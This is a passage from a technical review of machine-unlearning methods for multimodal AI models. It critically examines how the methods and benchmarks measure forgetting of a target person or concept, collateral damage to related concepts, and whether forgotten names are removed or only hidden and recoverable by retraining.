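SGPVT had the highest accuracy on related concepts in all 15 combinations of target and model, so the improvement is probably real, but it is small, ranging from 0.1 to 7.3 points and averaging about 2. For Trump on the 7B model, the best baseline lowered accuracy on related people by 68 points, and SGPVT reduced that loss by fewer than 3 points. Even this comparison is not quite fair, because SGPVT removed Trump less thoroughly. It scored 7.4% on Trump and the baseline scored 3.7%, where lower is better, yet Li, Zhang and colleagues present SGPVT's score as clearly better.

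Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues use a measure called DamageGap to separate damage near the target concept from general damage. DamageGap is the share of accuracy preserved on unrelated control concepts minus the share preserved on neighbouring concepts. For Trump on the 7B model, a rough version that uses general benchmarks in place of control concepts gives 0.72 for the best baseline and 0.69 for SGPVT. Both models kept about 98% of their benchmark scores, so the benchmarks alone would have shown almost none of the damage.

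The component tests, with Biden as the target on the 7B model, are less convincing than the main results:

| Training | Biden | Related people |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent alone | 8.0% | 68.5% |
| With a KL loss on altered tokens | 12.0% | 70.5% |
| … altering only the tokens with the most attention | 10.0% | 73.0% |
| … and controlling the cosine similarity | 4.0% | 74.9% |

The KL loss alone made forgetting less effective, as one would expect if it sometimes rewards naming the target. The version without cosine control scores the same as ordinary gradient ascent with a KL penalty in the main results. The 1.9-point gain over that baseline on related people therefore comes from the rotation. With 100 pictures of each of Biden's three related people, the gain is about six pictures.

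Changing the schedule made little difference either. Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the period from 5 to 100 steps in runs of 12 steps, and accuracy on related people stayed between 67% and 75%. With $s_{\min} = 0.4$ and a period of 100, the similarity never falls below 0.90 in such a run, while a period of 20 covers nearly the whole range. The exact similarity of the artificial neighbours can't be very important if both periods work about equally well, and it matters far less than the number of training steps.

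The choice of test concepts may also hide some of the benefit. SGPVT protects a neighbourhood in visual feature space, but GPT-4 listed the test concepts by their relationships to the target. Trump's list, for example, includes his wife, his daughter and Hillary Clinton. A test with photographs of people who look like Trump would fit the method better.

### The proof has the wrong sign

Li, Zhang and colleagues' theorem on similarity measures the damage to a concept by how far the model's output for it has moved:

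$$Q = \|M_\theta(v_i) - M_{\theta_0}(v_i)\|^2$$

Here $v_i$ contains the concept's features, and $M_\theta$ and $M_{\theta_0}$ are the edited and original models. If $v_C$ contains the target's features and $y$ is the output that forgetting aims for, a training step of size $\eta$ is supposed to change the damage by

$$\Delta Q \approx -\eta K\cos(v_C, v_i),\qquad K = 4\,\|M_\theta(v_C)-y\|\;\|M_\theta(v_i)-M_{\theta_0}(v_i)\|\;\|J\|^2,$$

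where $J$ describes how the output responds to the weights. $K$ is zero when training starts, so the first-order term vanishes. Later $K$ is positive, and the minus sign means that the damage *decreases*, fastest for the most similar concepts. Taken literally, forgetting Trump would repair the model's recognition of Biden.

The mistake comes from replacing a dot product with the product of the two vectors' lengths, which is correct only if the vectors point the same way. Suppose the output is a single number that was originally 1 for both people, and the goal of forgetting is to bring the target's output to 0. Partway through training, the target's output is 0.8 and the neighbour's has fallen to 0.9. The differences are 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 for the target and 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for the neighbour, and their product is −0.08. The minus sign in front of the product makes this an increase in damage, which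 is correct. Using the lengths gives +0.08, which the minus sign wrongly turns into a decrease.

A corrected version would still predict more damage to similar concepts. If the gradients overlap as the proof assumes, the first step moves a neighbouring concept's output in proportion to that concept's cosine similarity with the target. $Q$ is the square of that movement, so it would be about three times as large for a concept with a cosine of 0.7 as for one with 0.4. However, this applies to a loss that pulls the output towards a fixed value, whereas SGPVT uses gradient ascent.

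The appendix also gives a theorem that training will converge with related concepts preserved. The theorem assumes that the similarity of the artificial neighbours increases by steps $\alpha(t)$ whose sum is infinite. A cosine similarity that starts at 0.4 can increase by at most 0.6, so no schedule meets this condition. SGPVT's actual schedule also goes both up and down. The case for the method therefore depends entirely on the experiments.

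### Removing harmful weight changes

A method can also protect related concepts after the model has been trained to forget. In *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduce SMFA. They train separate weight changes for forgetting and retention, then delete the parts of the forgetting change that conflict with the retention change. Like the null-space constraint of Wang, Niu and colleagues, SMFA limits how the weights change, but it does so after training and one weight at a time.

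One round of fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse questions about the people to forget, along with a few examples to keep. Its changes to the weights form a matrix $F$. A separate round, starting from the same original model, trains only on the examples to keep and produces a matrix $A$, which Zeng and colleagues call the retaining anchor. SMFA deletes an entry of $F$ if it meets two conditions:

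$$A_{ij}F_{ij} < 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad |F_{ij}| > k\,\frac{\|F\|}{\|A\|}\,|A_{ij}|,$$

with $k = 5$. The model then receives what is left of $F$. The anchor serves only to choose the deletions, and SMFA never adds it to the weights.

Suppose $F$ is five times as large as $A$ overall. The threshold is then 25 times the anchor's entry. If the anchor would raise a weight by 0.001 and the forgetting lowers it by 0.04, the signs conflict and 0.04 exceeds the threshold of 0.025, so SMFA deletes the change. If the anchor would raise the weight by 0.002, the threshold is 0.05, so SMFA keeps the change.

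This is strange, because the anchor's signal to raise the weight is stronger in the second case. Zeng and colleagues reason that large forgetting changes can overwhelm the retention signal. That explains why SMFA deletes them, but not why the rule leaves a conflicting change in place when the anchor's signal is stronger.

The SMFA experiments used 1,000 invented people with computer-generated faces. The ablation below used LLaVA-OneVision-7B, with 5% of the data marked for forgetting. The scores are ROUGE-L. "Facts" covers answers about a pictured person's private details, and "description" covers answers about what is visible in the picture.

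| Version | Facts about forgotten people | Facts about retained people | Description of forgotten people's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.676 | 0.705 | 0.686 |
| Forgetting without deletions | 0.312 | 0.486 | 0.629 |
| Delete all conflicting signs | 0.641 | 0.682 | 0.677 |
| Delete all large changes | 0.637 | 0.681 | 0.672 |
| Delete only where both conditions hold | 0.460 | 0.622 | 0.655 |

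The deletions restored 62% of the lost facts about retained people but undid 41% of the forgetting. Both changes are partly due to the edit being smaller. If shrinking every entry of $F$ reduced the forgetting and the damage to retained people in proportion, keeping 59% of the forgetting would leave the retained people at about 0.575. SMFA's 0.622 is higher, so the choice of entries seems to help, though Zeng and colleagues did not run this comparison. The forgotten people are still only half forgotten compared with a model that had never learned about them, which scored 0.243.

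SMFA trains on only as many retention examples as forgetting examples, so most of the retained people were not used in this training. Its retention score is therefore more informative than a score on people the model was just trained on. But Zeng and colleagues chose the faces at random and didn't measure whether the damage is greater for people who resemble a forgotten person. Their results show average damage, and the damage could be much greater for look-alikes.

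### Protected neighbours and everyone else

Newer image-generation results suggest that a concept in the retain set can survive almost intact, even when it is very close to the target. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that make a picture in two to eight steps instead of the usual 50 or more. Its method, CePU, trains a generator to avoid the target while a second loss keeps its predictions for other prompts close to the original model's.

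After the German shepherd was removed, the model generated 500 pictures of each of five related breeds. The figures show how often a classifier recognised the intended breed. FADE is an earlier method designed to preserve neighbouring concepts.

| Breed | Before | After FADE | After CePU |
|---|---|---|---|
| German shepherd (target) | 98.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Malinois | 35.2% | 22.4% | 35.0% |
| Norwegian elkhound | 61.8% | 58.2% | 57.8% |
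| Labrador retriever | 98.2% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Rottweiler | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Golden retriever | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the five related breeds | 79.04% | 75.28% | 77.76% |

Almost all of the difference between the methods comes from the Malinois, a Belgian shepherd that many people mistake for a German shepherd. An average over many breeds would have hidden this difference. CePU's average loss of 1.3 points is very small compared with the earlier results, but the training set-up for objects aims to retain every class except the target.

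For celebrities, Patel and colleagues used only prompts about "a woman" or "a man" in the retention loss, and did not train on any other named people. After CePU removed Angelina Jolie from one generator, a classifier recognised four other actors in 55.1% of the generator's pictures of them, down from 68.0%. After it removed Brad Pitt, the rate was 58.6%. The corresponding rates for SafetyDPO, the next best of the methods that train on similar pairs of pictures, were 32.8% and 46.9%.

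CePU therefore protected the actors better than the closest competing methods, but the actors still lost 9 to 13 points, while the dogs lost about one. Dogs and actors differ in other ways, and Patel and colleagues used different settings for them, so the retain set may not explain the whole gap. The four actors, Gal Gadot, Scarlett Johansson, Bradley Cooper and Jake Gyllenhaal, were not selected for resembling Jolie or Pitt, and a closer look-alike might have lost more.

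## What the tests show about forgetting and collateral damage

A retention score depends on which people the researchers include in the test. Chen and colleagues tested AUVIC on VCUBench, which they built for the purpose. It includes group photographs, in which the model has to stop naming one person but still name the others.

### VCUBench and its scores

VCUBench covers five public figures. For each one, it has portraits, group photographs that include the person, and portraits of other celebrities for comparison. It also has group photographs that show none of the five. Chen and colleagues discarded pictures that the original LLaVA-1.5 misidentified and paired each remaining picture with twenty questions about who is present, where people are standing and what the scene suggests. This makes over 15,000 combinations of image, question and answer, but possibly fewer than 800 separate pictures.

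Let $N_t$ be the number of group photographs that include the target, and $N_t^-$ the number of those in which the model doesn't name the target. Let $N_o$ be the number of tests on other people, and $N_o^+$ the number in which the model names the person correctly. The forgetting score $F$, the retention score $R$ and the combined score are

$$F=\frac{N_t^-}{N_t},\qquad R=\frac{N_o^+}{N_o},\qquad \text{combined}=\frac{2FR}{F+R}.$$

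Chen and colleagues call these target forgetting accuracy, non-target retain accuracy and group retain–forget F1. The combined score is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either part is low. They also report how often the model fails to name the target in portraits, its accuracy on science questions with pictures, and the perplexity of its captions. They use perplexity to measure fluency, and it is lower when the words are more predictable to the model.

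Suppose the test consists of ten photographs of Tilda Marrow, each with one other glacier presenter.

| The model's answer to all ten photographs | Forgetting | Retention | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names both people | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Names nobody ("two people on the ice") | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Describes Marrow and names the presenter | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Calls Marrow by a footballer's name and names the presenter | 100% | 100% | 100% |

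Any answer that omits the target's name counts as forgetting, so a model that names nobody gets full marks. The combined score reveals this failure, but it still gives full marks to the model that confidently calls Marrow by the wrong name. Jia and colleagues counted wrong names separately when they tested HFRU, and VCUBench needs a similar count.

The two main scores can also be used to distinguish selective forgetting from general silence. Suppose a model names everyone before an edit, and afterwards fails to name people in a random 60% of cases, whoever they are. Then $F$ is 60% and $R$ is 40%. The sum is 100% at any rate of random silence, even if the original model was imperfect, provided it recognised the target and the others equally often. The quantity $F+R-100$ is therefore a rough measure of selectivity, with 0 for random silence and 100 for a perfect edit.

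### AUVIC against other methods

Chen and colleagues compared AUVIC with gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, Single Image Unlearning and preference optimisation. The last of these trains the model to answer questions about the target with something like "I don't know". These are their results for Donald Trump, with selectivity added:

| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Combined | Selectivity |
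|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 84.48% | 30.17% | 44.46% | 14.7 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 85.86% | 26.55% | 40.56% | 12.4 |
| Preference optimisation | 49.14% | 54.48% | 51.67% | 3.6 |
| Single Image Unlearning | 92.35% | 63.49% | 75.25% | 55.8 |
| AUVIC | 93.64% | 83.17% | 88.10% | 76.8 |

And these are the averages over all targets:

| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Combined | Selectivity |
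|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 67.67% | 30.12% | 37.64% | −2.2 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 77.36% | 32.99% | 43.80% | 10.4 |
| Preference optimisation | 49.87% | 55.91% | 50.19% | 5.8 |
| AUVIC | 96.99% | 75.34% | 84.94% | 72.3 |

Gradient ascent scores only nine points below AUVIC on forgetting Trump. But most of its score comes from silencing the model generally, and on average it was no more selective than an edit that silenced the model at random. AUVIC was much more selective. In Chen and colleagues' example, a model edited with AUVIC answers a question about a photograph of Trump and Biden with "Joe Biden and a man with blonde hair".

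The most informative comparison is with Single Image Unlearning, because the two methods made the model forget Trump about equally well, but AUVIC retained 20 points more. Single Image Unlearning is missing from the averages, so the comparison with AUVIC's strongest competitor covers only Trump. He also seems to be one of the easier cases for retention. If the averages include him, AUVIC's mean retention for the remaining targets is about 74%.

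Neither table has a row for the original model, so 83.17% is hard to interpret. AUVIC lowered accuracy by about 17 points if the original model named everyone correctly, but by only about 2 points if it named 85% of people correctly. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests of image generators by dividing accuracy after the edit by accuracy before it.

The general test did not reveal the damage. After gradient ascent was used to remove Trump, the model correctly named fewer than a third of the other people, yet it scored 63.07% on the science questions, the highest of the five methods and just above AUVIC's 63.05%.

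The AUVIC comparison also lacks an important baseline, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set. AUVIC's loss includes a term that protects other names, while gradient ascent alone has no such protection and the KL version only discourages differences between predictions on clean and altered data. Two comparisons from late 2026 suggest that the missing baseline would have been strong. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, it tied for the best overall score among ten methods. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) ranked it first of nine on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*. It lowered multiple-choice accuracy on new pictures of the forgotten concepts from 74.9% to 4.3%, but also lowered accuracy on the retained concepts from 72.3% to 48.5%. Plain gradient ascent left these accuracies at 64.8% and 61.0%, so it was barely selective in that test too.

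### What the ablation shows

In an ablation on Trump, Chen and colleagues also removed AUVIC's two main components, the adversarial perturbations and the Gumbel sampling that chooses which names to protect. The last column shows the combined score, recalculated from the first two columns.

| Version | Forgetting | Retention | Combined, as published | Combined, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
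| Neither component | 27.43% | 75.43% | 38.55% | 40.2% |
| Perturbations only | 89.14% | 64.57% | 72.37% | 74.9% |
| Anchor sampling only | 83.2% | 60.43% | 70.98% | 70.0% |
| Both | 93.64% | 83.17% | 88.10% | 88.1% |

Each component on its own greatly increased forgetting but reduced retention. Retention rose above its starting point only when Chen and colleagues used both. It reached 83%, but would have been about 50% if the two effects had added up, so the case for the full method depends on a large interaction between the components. Chen and colleagues write that the perturbations contributed most, and the results support this by a modest margin.

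The version with neither component has a selectivity of 2.9. It failed to name Trump in about 27% of cases and other people in about 25%. An unedited model that recognises three quarters of the people in group photographs would score the same, so this version may have forgotten almost nothing. If so, the full method improved the model's naming of other people by about eight points, as HFRU did for the people it was meant to keep.

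Anchor sampling alone had a stranger effect. It raised forgetting by 56 points and lowered retention by 15, roughly the opposite of what a component meant to protect other people should do. The preservation loss, which also raises the scores of people who aren't in the picture, may have taught the model to call Trump by somebody else's name. VCUBench would count that mistake as successful forgetting, and retention would fall when the model misnamed other people. The perturbations might then counteract this tendency, though it is not obvious how. Counting the wrong names in each version would test this explanation.

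A simpler possibility is that the four versions stopped at different points in training, or that the results vary a lot between runs. We can't tell with only one result for each version.

### Checks on the published figures

Three of the combined scores in the ablation don't match the formula, while all five in the main table for Trump do. Chen and colleagues might have computed a combined score for each of several runs and averaged these, which can give a lower result than applying the formula to the averages, but never a higher one. That could explain the first two mismatches but not the third, where the published score is 70.98% and the formula gives 70.0%. It also can't explain AUVIC's average over all targets, which is published as 84.94% although the other two averages allow at most 84.8%. These errors are too small to change the ranking, but they suggest that nobody checked the tables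 carefully.

The number of targets is also inconsistent. The description of VCUBench mentions five public figures, but the table of averages covers six target concepts. The sixth target might come from outside the benchmark, or one of the numbers might be a mistake.

Chen and colleagues report that AUVIC had the lowest perplexity on average, but for Trump, preference optimisation scored lower (7.58 against 8.14). The measure itself is doubtful, because the formula gives every masked name a probability of one divided by the size of the vocabulary. This is meant to avoid penalising a model for leaving out a forgotten name, but LLaVA-1.5 has about 32,000 tokens, so each masked token counts as a very improbable word. Replacing one token with a masked name would raise the perplexity of a twenty-token caption from 7.4 to about 11.2. A model that names nobody therefore appears more fluent, which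 may partly explain why preference optimisation, which trains refusals, did so well.

The retention score might also be measured on names that AUVIC's training protected. VCUBench tests retention on public figures, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether they kept these people off AUVIC's list of protected names. They also don't describe a split between training and test photographs.

Chen and colleagues report no error bars, but their percentages suggest how large the test was. For Trump, all six forgetting and retention scores of the two gradient ascent methods and preference optimisation are whole numbers out of 580. Gradient ascent's 84.48%, for instance, is 490/580. This would fit 29 group photographs with twenty questions each. The scores of AUVIC and Single Image Unlearning don't fit this pattern. No whole number out of 580 gives AUVIC's 83.17%, for example. In the ablation, four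 of the six scores for the reduced versions of AUVIC are whole numbers out of 175. Perhaps some scores are averages over several runs, or perhaps different versions were tested on different numbers of pictures. Different numbers of pictures would undermine the ablation, because its main finding depends on comparing AUVIC's 83.17% with the scores of the reduced versions.

The evidence that AUVIC beats gradient ascent on retention is much stronger than the evidence that it beats Single Image Unlearning. If there were really 29 photographs, and the twenty answers about each one were either all right or all wrong, the standard error of AUVIC's retention score would be about 7 points. Its 20-point lead over Single Image Unlearning would then be less than twice the standard error of the difference, while its 53-point lead over gradient ascent would be nearly five times the standard error. This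 calculation is pessimistic because answers about the same photograph will often differ.

Nobody seems to have replicated AUVIC's results. The obvious places to look for an independent test are *Open-MMUnlearning* and Chew and colleagues' comparison, but neither includes AUVIC.

### Forgetting and damage as a curve

A single pair of scores is only one point on a curve. Li, Zhang and colleagues traced such a curve for SGPVT by varying its training steps. The combined score in the table comes from applying VCUBench's formula to their results, with forgetting equal to 100% minus accuracy on the target.

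| Training steps | Accuracy on the target | Accuracy on related concepts | Accuracy on general benchmarks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 98.48% | 57.79% | 24.5% |
| 15 | 12% | 72.13% | 56.19% | 79.3% |
| 30 | 0% | 0.51% | 47.94% | 1.0% |

The same method can therefore forget too little, work fairly well or do severe damage, depending on when training stops. Between steps 5 and 15, the model lost 74 points of accuracy on the target and 26 on related concepts, or about a third of a point of damage for each point of forgetting. After step 15, it lost the last 12 points on the target and a further 72 on related concepts, or about six points of damage for each point of forgetting. Target accuracy had already reached zero by step 20, so further training could only do harm. Over the whole range, general accuracy fell by less than ten points, while accuracy on related concepts fell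 almost to zero.

Li, Zhang and colleagues don't name the target in this experiment. It was probably Joe Biden, since the original model's accuracy on his related people was 98.5%, nearly the same as the sweep's figure after 5 steps. If so, the sweep doesn't agree well with their main results, where accuracy on Biden's related people was 75.5% after 20 steps with a weaker KL penalty. In the sweep, it had already fallen to 72.13% after 15 steps.

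A fair comparison between two methods should therefore hold forgetting constant and compare retention, or compare the whole curves. On Trump, AUVIC can be fairly compared with Single Image Unlearning, which happened to reach a comparable level of forgetting, but not with preference optimisation, which stopped at 49% forgetting and might have moved far along its curve with more training.

The learning rate has a similar effect. Chew and colleagues compared two methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B: KL Min, which combines gradient ascent with a KL penalty on retained examples, and RMU, which pushes the target's activations towards a random vector. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU did much better and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At $5\times10^{-5}$, KL Min did much better. Many benchmarks use one setting for every method, so that choice can determine which one does best. Chen and colleagues report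 no separate tuning for the methods they compare with AUVIC.

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) examined the effect more systematically in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*. They trained models on multiple-choice questions about pictures, used six methods at three learning rates to make them unlearn 100 of the questions, and compared the resulting models with one trained only on the retained questions. They tested 234 unlearned models, with several random seeds for two of the three base models. In 64 of the unlearned models, accuracy on the retained questions fell below 70%, which the researchers count as collapse.

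At the lowest learning rate, the LLaVA methods that forgot most generally scored closest to the retrained model. At the highest rate, this pattern almost completely reversed, and on one dataset, every method that forgot more was further from the retrained model. Training on random wrong answers gave the lowest accuracy on the questions the model was meant to forget at every learning rate, and at the highest rate on that dataset, it was also furthest from the retrained model.

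The reversal happened because the retrained models still answered 77% to 85% of the forgotten questions, often by using what they had learned from other questions. An unlearned model that scores 30% has therefore forgotten too much. This matters less for a naming question about Marrow, since a model that has never seen her can't work out her name from other people's photographs. It does matter for multiple-choice questions about faces, where a score well below chance doesn't mean more thorough forgetting.

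### What four benchmarks can detect

VCUBench, MMUBench++, MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR test different things, and a method can do well on one while causing damage that only another would expose. Li, Zhang and colleagues built MMUBench++ for SGPVT by adding related concepts to MMUBench, the benchmark from *Single Image Unlearning*.

| Benchmark | What the model forgets | Damage that the scores can show | Problems that the scores can miss |
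|---|---|---|---|
| VCUBench | Public figures it learned in its original training | Failure to name people who appear beside the target | Extra damage to people who resemble the target; wrong names for the target; loss of written facts |
| MMUBench++ | Public figures, fictional characters and a dog breed from its original training | Loss of family members, colleagues and other related concepts that were absent from the unlearning data | Failures in group photographs; damage to look-alikes with no other connection to the target |
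| MLLMU-Bench | Invented people it learned in fine-tuning | Loss of other invented people, real celebrities and written facts | Extra damage to look-alikes; damage specific to removing older knowledge |
| CLEAR | Invented people it learned in fine-tuning | Loss of other people in pictures or in text | Recognition that survives in new pictures; extra damage to look-alikes |

MMUBench++ is the best of the four for measuring damage to related concepts. It has 100 pictures of each concept and keeps over 90 of the target concept's pictures for testing. Its main bias is that the filter for recognisable concepts removes obscure relatives and colleagues, whom the model may forget most easily.

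MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR are larger in other respects. Sarwar and colleagues list 500 invented people, 153 celebrities and 20,700 questions for MLLMU-Bench, and 200 invented people with 3,700 pictures for CLEAR. Because these people are invented, a researcher can train a second model without them and see what successful forgetting should look like. VCUBench and MMUBench++ don't allow this comparison, since nobody is going to retrain LLaVA and CLIP on data that excludes a real person such as Donald Trump.

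*CUSE* (2026) describes MLLMU-Bench as having separate sets for the forgotten people, for generalisation after unlearning, for the retained people and for real celebrities. The questions are multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank or open-ended, and come with and without pictures, which can expose damage that one type of question would miss. When Wang, Niu and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove a tenth of the people, the model scored 41.7% on picture questions about forgotten people and 47.5% on those about retained people, which looks mildly selective. On text-only questions, however, it scored 45.4% for forgotten people and 33.2% for retained people.

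The disadvantage is that recent fine-tuning may be easier to undo than older knowledge. Chew and colleagues ran the same unlearning method on real and invented faces and landmarks. Accuracy on the invented ones fell sharply within the first pass through the data, but much more slowly on the real ones. They also prove that forgetting fine-tuned knowledge need not damage other knowledge, because one can return to the model from before fine-tuning, whereas forgetting older knowledge must do some damage. The second half of the proof assumes that any change to the weights harms other knowledge by an amount that grows with the square of the change. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. It also comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the experiment is better evidence than the proof.

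Another problem with MLLMU-Bench is that models often fail to learn its people properly in the first place. With Khan and colleagues' usual training recipe, LLaVA correctly answered 18.9% of the questions about the people to be forgotten, compared with 6.2% for a model that had never learned about them. That leaves about 13 points in which to measure unlearning, and with 100 questions the sampling error is too large to rank methods within that range. With much more intensive training on a smaller group, the model named 62.2% of the people correctly, compared with 0% for a model that had not trained on them. A score based on shared words showed a smaller gap between the same two models, 45.2% against 27.6%, because the biographies use similar wording.

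*Open-MMUnlearning* supports this. It trained some models on MLLMU-Bench's people and others without them, then measured how well each score separated the two groups, using the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher than one from the second, where 0.5 is chance. Multiple-choice accuracy reached only 0.604 and fill-in-the-blank accuracy 0.626, while BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure overlap in wording, reached 0.910 and 0.870. These results are compatible with Khan and colleagues' complaint about shared words, since a score can rank models reliably even when the differences are small. But many of the published comparisons on MLLMU-Bench, including those for MMUNLEARNER and contrastive visual forgetting, rely on multiple-choice accuracy, so differences of two or three points between these methods mean very little.

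A measure of forgetting that combines many scores can still be misleading. On the composite measure in *Open-MMUnlearning*, where higher is better, a model that had learned about the people to be forgotten scored 0.687 before unlearning, and one that had never learned about them scored 0.696. A model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 0.774, far better than the one that had never learned about them, but its usefulness on everything else fell from 0.421 to 0.066.

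To test whether a model has forgotten a visual concept, it is essential to use pictures that weren't used in unlearning. Chew and colleagues built a benchmark, GEMMU, with 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, using five examples of each concept for training and ten for testing. Models forgot the training pictures more thoroughly than new pictures of the same concept. For retained concepts, they also did better on the training pictures than on new ones. The gap was much larger for questions with pictures than for text-only questions. According to their survey of benchmarks, CLEAR tests models on the same data used for unlearning, MLLMU-Bench separates the two only partly, and MMUBench separates them for the concepts to forget but not for those to retain. GEMMU uses new pictures for both, but it tests only the retained concepts that the model was trained on during unlearning,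 so it can't measure how unlearning affects knowledge of people left out of the retain set.

*SALMUBench* (2026) scores damage to associations with other people separately from damage to the target person's other associations. In Marrow's case, this would distinguish an edit that harms recognition of the second presenter from one that removes too much about Marrow herself.

*Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Tan et al., 2026) extends CLEAR and MLLMU-Bench to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Such a model might name Marrow in its reasoning but not in its final answer, and a benchmark that scores only the final answer would count her as forgotten. The extended versions also count unsupported replacements, such as another person's name, as failures.

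## Whether the concept is removed or only hidden

A model that no longer answers "Tilda Marrow" to "Who is this?" may have lost the features that distinguish her face, or it may only have stopped linking them to her name. Both cases produce the same score on the naming question, but a name that is only hidden could be much easier to recover.

To tell whether a concept was removed or only hidden, researchers change the question or train the model further. The results of most of these tests can have another explanation, which a good experiment has to rule out.

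| Test | Sign that the concept is still there | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded naming question | The name returns | Few, since the model has to produce the name itself |
| Yes/no question | "Yes" to the target's pictures | A tendency to answer "yes" to any name |
| Related context, such as a profession | The name returns | A good guess from the hint |
| Training on a few pictures of the target | The name returns quickly | The model learns the face afresh |
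| Training on unrelated pictures | The name returns at all | For yes/no questions, a general shift towards "yes" |

### Thirteen methods, one set of faces

*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, May 2026) applied all these tests to 13 methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It used the ten faces from HFRU's tests, with three people to forget and seven to keep. Eight methods train the whole model, three train only the vision encoder, and two (MMUnlearner and SLUG) change selected weights.

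The table gives results for eight of the methods. UNDIAL trains a model to copy its own predictions with the target's tokens made less likely. WGA is gradient ascent weighted towards tokens the model is still confident about, and RAZOR edits encoder layers chosen by their gradients. The scores are percentages defined as in HFRU's own tests, so higher is better for both forgetting and retention.

| Method | Naming: forgetting / retention | Reworded: forgetting | Yes/no: forgetting / retention | With context: forgetting / retention |
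|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.67 / 81.14 | 17.00 | 2.00 / 99.14 | 10.33 / 95.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 100 / 0 | 100 | 100 / 0.14 | 100 / 0.43 |
| UNDIAL | 99.67 / 2.71 | 100 | 36.00 / 83.43 | 99.00 / 11.71 |
| RMU | 54.00 / 40.57 | 98.00 | 23.33 / 94.29 | 20.67 / 79.86 |
| WGA | 39.67 / 93.43 | 46.00 | 76.67 / 97.71 | 36.00 / 98.29 |
| RAZOR | 94.00 / 40.29 | 93.00 | 7.00 / 95.00 | 85.00 / 65.57 |
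| SLUG | 95.67 / 21.29 | 74.67 | 11.33 / 95.00 | 67.33 / 57.86 |
| MMUnlearner | 100 / 86.86 | 100 | 59.00 / 99.29 | 100 / 96.71 |
| HFRU | 99.67 / 99.14 | 99.67 | 96.00 / 99.43 | 99.67 / 99.86 |

Five of the eight whole-model methods stopped the model from naming the three people in over 99% of their pictures, but the model also named the other seven people in fewer than 5% of theirs. The remaining methods were much less effective at stopping the model from naming the three people. With one of them, SatImp, the model named them slightly more often than before.

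Rewording the question made little difference for most methods, though it reduced SLUG's forgetting by 21 points. The yes/no questions revealed far more. After RAZOR, the model named the forgotten people in only 6% of their pictures but confirmed their names in 93%. After WGA, by contrast, it still named them in 60% of pictures but confirmed their names in only 23%, so a good score on yes/no questions does not prove removal either.

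The gradient ascent row also contradicts the earlier HFRU paper, where gradient ascent on the same model and faces produced a model that answered "yes" to nearly everything. Here the resulting model almost never answered "yes". A badly damaged model can apparently develop either habit, so its yes/no forgetting score is weak evidence of what it still recognises.

### What a hint brings back

For the context test, Lin, Jia and colleagues put a sentence before the question that described the person's profession or public role without giving the name. They conclude that this hint partly reactivated forgotten knowledge in models unlearned with several methods, including RMU, SatImp, WGA, RAZOR and SLUG.

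The hints also helped the original model, which named the three people about 12 points more often. SatImp and WGA gained only 5 and 4 points, which is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The gains of 33 and 28 points for RMU and SLUG would be stronger evidence, but hints about the retained people also raised these models' recognition of them, by 39 and 37 points. The hints seem to have helped these damaged models name people in general.

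The model may have guessed some of the recovered names from the hints. The hint for Alex Ferguson mentions football coaching, and few football coaches are as famous. The study has no control for this, such as showing the model a stranger's photograph with the same hint and counting how often it answers "Alex Ferguson". *OFFSIDE* (2025), a benchmark for removing misinformation from multimodal models, reports a related weakness in which models could still select a supposedly forgotten rumour when it appeared in the prompt.

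### How quickly the names return

To test durability, Lin, Jia and colleagues trained the unlearned models on between 1% and 100% of the forgotten people's photographs, using the original model's answers as labels. If they drew these from the 1,200 training pictures, 1% is 12 photographs, or about four per person. These are the results for the naming question:

| Method | Forgetting: before | After 1% | After 10% | After 25% | Retention: before | After 1% | After 25% |
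|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | 95.67 | 13.00 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 21.29 | 82.00 | 59.71 |
| RAZOR | 94.00 | 21.67 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 40.29 | 82.71 | 20.57 |
| UNDIAL | 99.67 | 85.33 | 80.67 | 3.67 | 2.71 | 64.86 | 65.86 |
| HFRU, stage one only | 99.67 | 99.00 | 97.00 | 18.00 | 90.57 | 85.00 | 58.43 |
| HFRU | 99.67 | 84.33 | 92.00 | 3.33 | 99.14 | 99.86 | 47.00 |
| MMUnlearner | 100 | 99.67 | 100 | 54.67 | 86.86 | 85.86 | 87.86 |

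A dozen photographs reversed 83 points of SLUG's forgetting, probably because the model had kept much of its information about the forgotten people. It could instead have learned the three faces very quickly, but the retention figures make that much less likely. None of the photographs showed any of the seven retained people, yet SLUG's model went from naming them in 21% of pictures to 82%, about the same as the original model. It could not have learned from the photographs what Arsène Wenger, one of the seven, looks like, so it must have kept that information all along.

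*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), which studies text models, proposes that unlearning may add a single mechanism that suppresses everything forgotten, so retraining on a small part of the material removes the mechanism and restores the rest. SLUG's results fit this explanation well, although its mechanism evidently also suppressed people who were meant to be retained.

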